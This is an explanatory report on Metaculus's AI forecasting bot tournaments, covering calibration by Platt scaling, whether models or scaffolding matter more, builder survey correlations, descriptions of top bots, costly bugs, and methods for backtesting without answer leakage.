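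ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast and q is the corrected one. If a is below 1, the formula pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle. A negative b lowers every forecast, which helps a bot that overestimates how often things happen. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a forecast of 90% becomes 81% and a forecast of 50% becomes 43%.

When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% on yes/no questions gives 0.25. Both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. They will carry over to a new season only if the bots keep making the same kind of error, so a builder who changes models may need to refit the scaling.

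A small correction can still change the result of a close comparison. Metaculus describes an earlier system that did worse than the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0999 against the crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead, but the researchers had not applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

### Did the model matter more than the scaffolding?

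For the first year, Metaculus held that the choice of model mattered most and that scaffolding, the code around the model, added much less. Its main evidence was that its own single-prompt bots did well against competitors with more elaborate designs.

| Season | Model in the best template-style bot | Rank | Bots entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th | 55 |
| Q4 2024 | o1-preview | 6th | 44 |
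| Q1 2025 | o1 | 1st | 45 |
| Q2 2025 | o3 | 2nd | 96 |
| Fall 2025 | — | 14th | 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th | 173 |

The clearest comparison is from the first quarter of 2025. The template bot won with o1, and Wilson and Bash report that it came 44th out of 45 with GPT-4o.

Scaffolding still mattered. Metaculus noted that twsummerbot, a hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and its smaller version, finished eighth in the same quarter. That was 36 places above the template running GPT-4o. The template's win also partly reflected Metaculus' willingness to pay for o1, a better model that most competitors had avoided because of its cost.

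That advantage had largely gone by Fall 2025, when 34 of the 39 builders who answered a survey were using frontier models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone has a good model. This would be true even if scaffolding had not improved, since bots with similar models can differ only in other ways. Metaculus also argues that newer models make better use of scaffolding. One piece of evidence is that a Metac Bot with agentic search, in which the model reads some results and then decides what to look for next, came tenth that season, four places above the best plain template.

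The template's fall in rank exaggerates the change in its standing, because the field grew so much. Sixth of 44 in late 2024 was in the top 14%, while the later finishes of 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 were both just outside the top 10%. The template was also at a disadvantage in Spring 2026 because Metaculus kept GPT-5.1 in its best bot all season, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside builders who answered the survey reported using the newer GPT-5.4. Some of their lead may therefore have come from the model.

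Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in models. The five best bots of Fall 2025 led a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points, a range with a midpoint of 8. Frontier models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month, so an 8-point lead equals roughly nine months of gains. The monthly rate fits the gap of about 16 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released 18 months apart.

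The full range of 5 to 11 points corresponds to about six to twelve months. It is probably too high for a typical well-built bot, because Metaculus picked the five best performers after the season, and some of their lead will have been luck. If those bots combined GPT-5 with other models, part of the estimated scaffolding gain came from the extra models.

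## What bot builders report: surveys and post-mortems

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in models, but the estimate doesn't identify which parts of a bot's code produce the gain. Most of the evidence on that comes from the builders. Metaculus surveys them after each season, and some have published their code or explained what went wrong.

### Two surveys with different answers

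After the Fall 2025 season, 39 builders, 29 of them prize winners, answered a Metaculus survey about how they made their bots. After Spring 2026, 58 builders responded. Metaculus's *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares 33 features of the Spring bots with their scores, using the 42 bots that forecast at least 100 questions. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

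| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps forecasts at a minimum and maximum | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculates explicit base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Tests the bot against the Community Prediction | −0.32 (winners only) | +0.17 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

A bot that caps its forecasts, for example between 3% and 97%, avoids the heavy penalty for a confident error. Among the Fall winners, 47% of the top 15 capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the rest. Explicit base rates were used by 40% of the top 15 and 7% of the rest. In Spring, neither practice was visibly related to score.

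The survey results are more consistent on research. In Fall, 34% of winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, and no non-winner did. In Spring, the related practice of checking similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets had the second-highest correlation of the 33 features, at +0.34. It was just ahead of web scraping, which means reading pages directly instead of relying on a search service's summary. Bots that made more model calls also did better in both seasons. Fall winners averaged about 28 calls a question and non-winners 7, and the Spring correlation was +0.20.

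None of the Spring results is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If none of the 33 features had any effect, about 1.7 (33 × 0.05) would still be expected to have a p-value below 0.05, and four did. Metaculus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the features from lowest p-value to highest, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. If a feature further down the list gets a lower result, the features above it take that result too. The resulting q-value is roughly the share of false findings to expect among that feature and all those above it.

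Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the lowest p-value, 0.007, with a correlation of +0.42. Multiplying that p-value by 33 gives about 0.23, far above the 0.05 that Metaculus required. Development hours had the fourth-lowest p-value, and 0.039 × 33 / 4 is about 0.32, so someone who accepted all four results should expect about one of them to be false. In the Fall survey, capping had a p-value of 0.005, which the same correction would raise to 0.165 if it were the lowest of 33.

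The two surveys also measured different things. The Fall figure for research sources uses the bots' total scores, which are lower when a bot misses questions, while the Spring analysis uses average scores, which aren't. Three of the Fall correlations cover only winners. With about 40 bots, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3, so the changes for research sources and development hours could easily be noise. The drop for capping is larger than noise would usually produce. But capping drew attention in Fall because it had the strongest correlation among winners, and results picked for their strength tend to be partly luck.

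### Why winners' answers can mislead

Most of the answers come from successful builders. In Spring, winners had to complete the survey before Metaculus paid them, and they made up 62% of the builders it analysed but only 28% of all participants. Metaculus had tried to get a broader sample in Fall by making anyone who didn't respond ineligible for Spring prizes, but only ten non-winners replied. The survey may not show that a practice ruins most of the bots that adopt it, because the builders it hurt are the least likely to answer.

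Looking only at winners can also hide the benefit of a practice that works. If capping helps, a mediocre bot that caps may narrowly win a prize, while a bot without caps has to be better in some other way to win one. Among the winners, the bots with caps could then look no better than the others, or even worse.

Builders may also understand a survey question differently. When Metaculus surveyed 19 winners in the second quarter of 2025, those who said they had tested their bots by creating and resolving custom questions had the largest advantage, 2,216 points over the season. At least one of them had apparently used existing Metaculus questions instead, which is much easier. Even accurate answers don't show how well a builder did something, so a method that works only when done carefully can have a correlation near zero with score. Builders with more money can also buy more model calls, more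 searches and a better model at once, which makes it hard to tell which of these helped.

### How some of the best bots work

Panshul42 won the tournament for the second quarter of 2025, and its maker then released the code. The bot wrote two kinds of research report on each question, an "outside view" of how often similar things had happened and an "inside view" of what was particular to the case. At first the reports came from Perplexity and AskNews. Later the bot did its own research in six or seven steps, searching Google and reading the pages it found. It then made five forecasts, two with Claude Sonnet, two with o4-mini and one with o3.

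Panshul42 improved the bot mostly by reading its output and judging the reasoning, and occasionally tested it against the Community Prediction on about 35 questions. Metaculus's *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) lists Panshul42's prize as $7,550. The bot scored 5,899 points in total and the template bot with o3 scored 5,131, a lead too small to rule out luck.

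TomL2bot, from the same season, allows a cleaner comparison because it and one of the Metac Bots both used Gemini 2.5 Pro. TomL2bot scored 3,288 points and the Metac Bot scored 1,535, but the intervals for their average scores overlap, so this comparison too is only suggestive. TomL2bot's maker, a former Metaculus employee who had written the original template prompts, kept the design simple, capped the forecasts, combined several runs and spent most of the effort on the final prompt.

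Jan Flatley-Feldman's nostreambot was the highest-placed open-source bot in Fall 2025 (9th) and Spring 2026 (11th). It asks several frontier models for a forecast and takes the median. Flatley-Feldman included Grok because its errors tend to differ from those of the other models, which makes the median more useful. For numeric questions, the bot draws a smooth curve through the models' percentiles using PCHIP, which keeps the curve from dipping between them. Flatley-Feldman borrowed this step from Panshul42. The bot's code repository, *metaculus bot*, builds on forecasting-tools and replaces the parts for research, aggregation and numeric answers.

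The Spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, is not open source, but Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* includes its maker's description. The bot runs several research processes at once, including AskNews, two Perplexity models and a GPT-5 search. Another process opens the links that will decide the question, takes screenshots and has a model read them, which can find tables or charts that a news search would miss. GreeneiBot2 then makes several forecasts, combines them and checks that the result follows the platform's rules before submitting it. It answered 288 of the 297 scored questions.

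Panshul42, nostreambot and GreeneiBot2 all use several sources and combine several forecasts, but so do many less successful bots. In Fall 2025, 86% of winners combined forecasts, and only about four did not. Metaculus declined to attribute GreeneiBot2's success to any part of its design.

Phil Godzin's bot, pgodzinai, has the longest record of strong results, which is better evidence of skill than a single win. It was the only bot on the bot team in late 2024, took second prize in the second quarter of 2025 and finished seventh in Spring 2026. Less is public about its design, but it used AskNews and, according to Metaculus, no fine-tuning (further training of a model on forecasting examples).

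Some leading builders keep their methods private. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's bot ranked first of 163 partway through the Summer 2026 season, but the company does not disclose how the bot works.

### What mistakes cost

In Spring 2026, 37 bot builders gave Metaculus advice for other builders, and Metaculus published it anonymously. Few had run controlled tests, so their explanations are often guesses. Their accounts of specific failures are more reliable, since a builder can usually see in the logs why a bot submitted a strange forecast.

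Many of the failures that lost the most points were simple bugs. Besides the 80 points it lost to a units error, nostreambot lost about 150 by missing ten questions, or about 15 points each, which is close to a top bot's average per question. Another builder said in 2025 that about 30% of their bot's individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, usually because the model gave percentiles in the wrong order.

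One bot lost about 90 points because of a convention in Metaculus's question wording. If a question asks whether something will happen before a certain date, forecasters should assume it hasn't happened yet. A bot that finds an earlier event matching the description may conclude that the answer is already Yes. The same misunderstanding caused a second builder's worst result, which was almost twice as bad as the next worst. The template prompt includes a sentence saying the criteria have not yet been satisfied, but a builder who writes a new prompt can easily leave it out.

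A bot that submits 50% when its money runs out can score worse than one that submits nothing. One builder added an expensive reasoning model to a group of cheap ones and used up the daily budget in about four questions. The bot then submitted 50% on everything else. If the other bots all forecast 20% on a question and that is the true probability, a forecast of 50% loses about 19 points on average, while submitting nothing scores zero. The same builder found that about two thirds of the bot's spending had gone on practice questions that didn't count.

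Other builders tried to outsmart the tournament. One noticed that their bot did badly when it predicted Yes, so they capped its forecasts on yes/no questions at 50%. The bot fell behind rivals that answered those questions correctly.

The clearest warning about complexity comes from a builder who finished 20th in Fall 2025 with two search services and a small committee of models. For Spring, the builder added more searches, a formula that pushed forecasts towards the extremes, blending with other people's predictions and a rule to skip questions when research was thin. The bot fell to about 63rd. The builder suspected that the new rule had made the bot miss questions and that some of the other changes had made each other's errors worse. But because the builder made so many changes at once and the field was larger, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

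Another builder started with 13 model roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several subject experts, and cut them to two models with fixed weights of 70% and 30%. The simpler bot did better. But the builder had also switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and thought this helped more than any change to the prompts, so the improvement doesn't prove that two roles are better than 13.

### Where builders disagree

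Extremizing means pushing a forecast away from 50% with a formula, for example turning 80% into 89%. It is usually justified on the grounds that a combined forecast is too cautious when each forecaster holds a different piece of the evidence. This argument is weak for a bot whose five runs all read the same news summary. Several builders tried extremizing and dropped it, and in Spring it had a correlation of −0.30 with performance (p = 0.055). Others found it useful to adjust forecasts after the model had answered. Both results can hold if the adjustment is fitted to a bot's past errors, as in Metaculus's test of Platt scaling, because the fit can also make forecasts less extreme when the bot has been overconfident.

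Builders also disagree about whether newer models help. One switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through Spring and blamed its overconfidence for a poor result, while another found the latest models little better than their predecessors. In the survey, among bots using flagship models, scores correlated only weakly with a later release date (+0.14) and with using Opus 4.6 (+0.16). The evidence for upgrading by several generations, such as from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, is much stronger than the evidence for switching to every new release.

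Bot builders disagree about multi-agent designs, in which several copies of a model take different roles, partly over what the roles are for. One builder called debate between models "powerful", and others recommended a separate model for routine jobs such as extracting the final number. Another built a single agent that did everything and found that its reasoning became less coherent as it grew longer. When that builder divided the work among several agents, the main agent relied too heavily on the others' output.

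In the Spring survey, breaking a question into smaller ones and researching each had a correlation of +0.24, compared with −0.07 for having a model criticise its own forecast and −0.10 for working through scenarios. None of these correlations is significant, but they fit many builders' view that extra steps help more when they are used to find information than when they are used to reconsider it.

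Builders' experiences may also differ because the same code suits some models better than others. FutureSearch ran identical models and prompts through its own research software and through the software supplied by the models' developers. GPT-5.5 did better with its developer's software, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at the same high reasoning setting.

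The strongest advocate of base rates built a library of them, let the model move only a limited distance from the starting figure, and called this the most important part of the bot. Wilson and Bash report that ManticAI, the best outside entrant in the first quarter of 2025, also used base rates, along with news, economic data and other people's forecasts. The Spring correlation of +0.02 counts against base rates, and some builders prefer to teach a model general judgment because no set of rules covers every case. A bad method can also produce a bad base rate. *The Basean Loom, and arguing for self-review*, on Entropic Thoughts, describes a tournament bot that derived base rates from conditional probabilities but did so poorly.

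### Testing without seeing the answer

Most of these disputes persist because builders can't easily test one change at a time. They can backtest a bot on questions that have already resolved, but the answers can leak to it through its searches or its model's training data. Filtering searches by date doesn't fully prevent leaks, because a page first published before the event may have changed since.

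Leaks make every bot look good. They can also make more thorough searching look like a large improvement even if it does nothing for live questions, because a bot that searches more thoroughly will find more leaked answers.

FutureSearch handles the search problem by giving its bot a frozen copy of part of the web. Its benchmark has 1,907 past questions, each with tens of thousands of pages saved before the answer was known, and the server returns nothing later than the simulated date. The company compares two versions of a bot question by question, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty and lets it detect improvements too small to see in one tournament season. Its leading system beat the best single model by 0.010 on a scale similar to the Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003.

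One run through the benchmark costs about $2,000, more than a quarter of Panshul42's prize. Freezing the web also doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the questions must be newer than the model's training data. FutureSearch, which sells access to its forecaster, acknowledges that a team can tune its bot too closely to its own benchmark, and it still relies on live tournaments as the final check.

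MiniBench is a cheaper alternative. Its two-week rounds use live questions, so the answers can't leak, and 54% of builders in the Fall survey found it useful for improving their bots. Its scores are noisy, however, and automated questions are only part of the reason. If scores vary as much from question to question as GreeneiBot2's did in Spring, a round of 60 questions measures a bot's average only to within about eight points, which is as large as the whole advantage of a well-built bot over a simple one. Running the old and new versions of a bot side by side would help. One builder planned to do this after changing a bot too quickly to learn from the results.

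Logging is the other method that builders recommend. If a bot saves everything its searches return, the builder can later give the same material to a different prompt or model without searching again. The news was saved before the answer was known, so it can't leak the answer. This works only for builders who start saving early, and it can't test a new search method. Logs also help builders find bugs. One builder counted how often each model's reply failed and why, and another had the bot track its own scores, which made calibration problems visible immediately.

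### Hobbyists and hours of work

Hobbyists and students took the top three prizes in the second quarter of 2025, ahead of three commercial teams. Panshul42 and CumulativeBot each took 41 to 80 hours to build, and pgodzinai took 16 to 40. In Spring 2026, seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists. Bot makers therefore don't need a company's resources to place near the top, but comparing the odds of hobbyists and companies would require knowing how many of each entered.

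The correlation between development hours and performance was 0.20 in the survey of early 2025 winners, 0.08 in Fall and 0.32 in Spring. With small samples, a true correlation of about 0.2 could produce all three figures. Hours would then account for only around 4% of the variation in scores.

The Fall survey answers suggest that the first few dozen hours matter most. Non-winners mostly reported few hours, and every builder who reported more than 80 hours won some money, but the top ten ranged from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work. This fits the builders' accounts of failures, since fixing missed questions and unit errors takes some time but not months. However, the causation may also run the other way, because builders whose bots do well have more reason to keep working on them.
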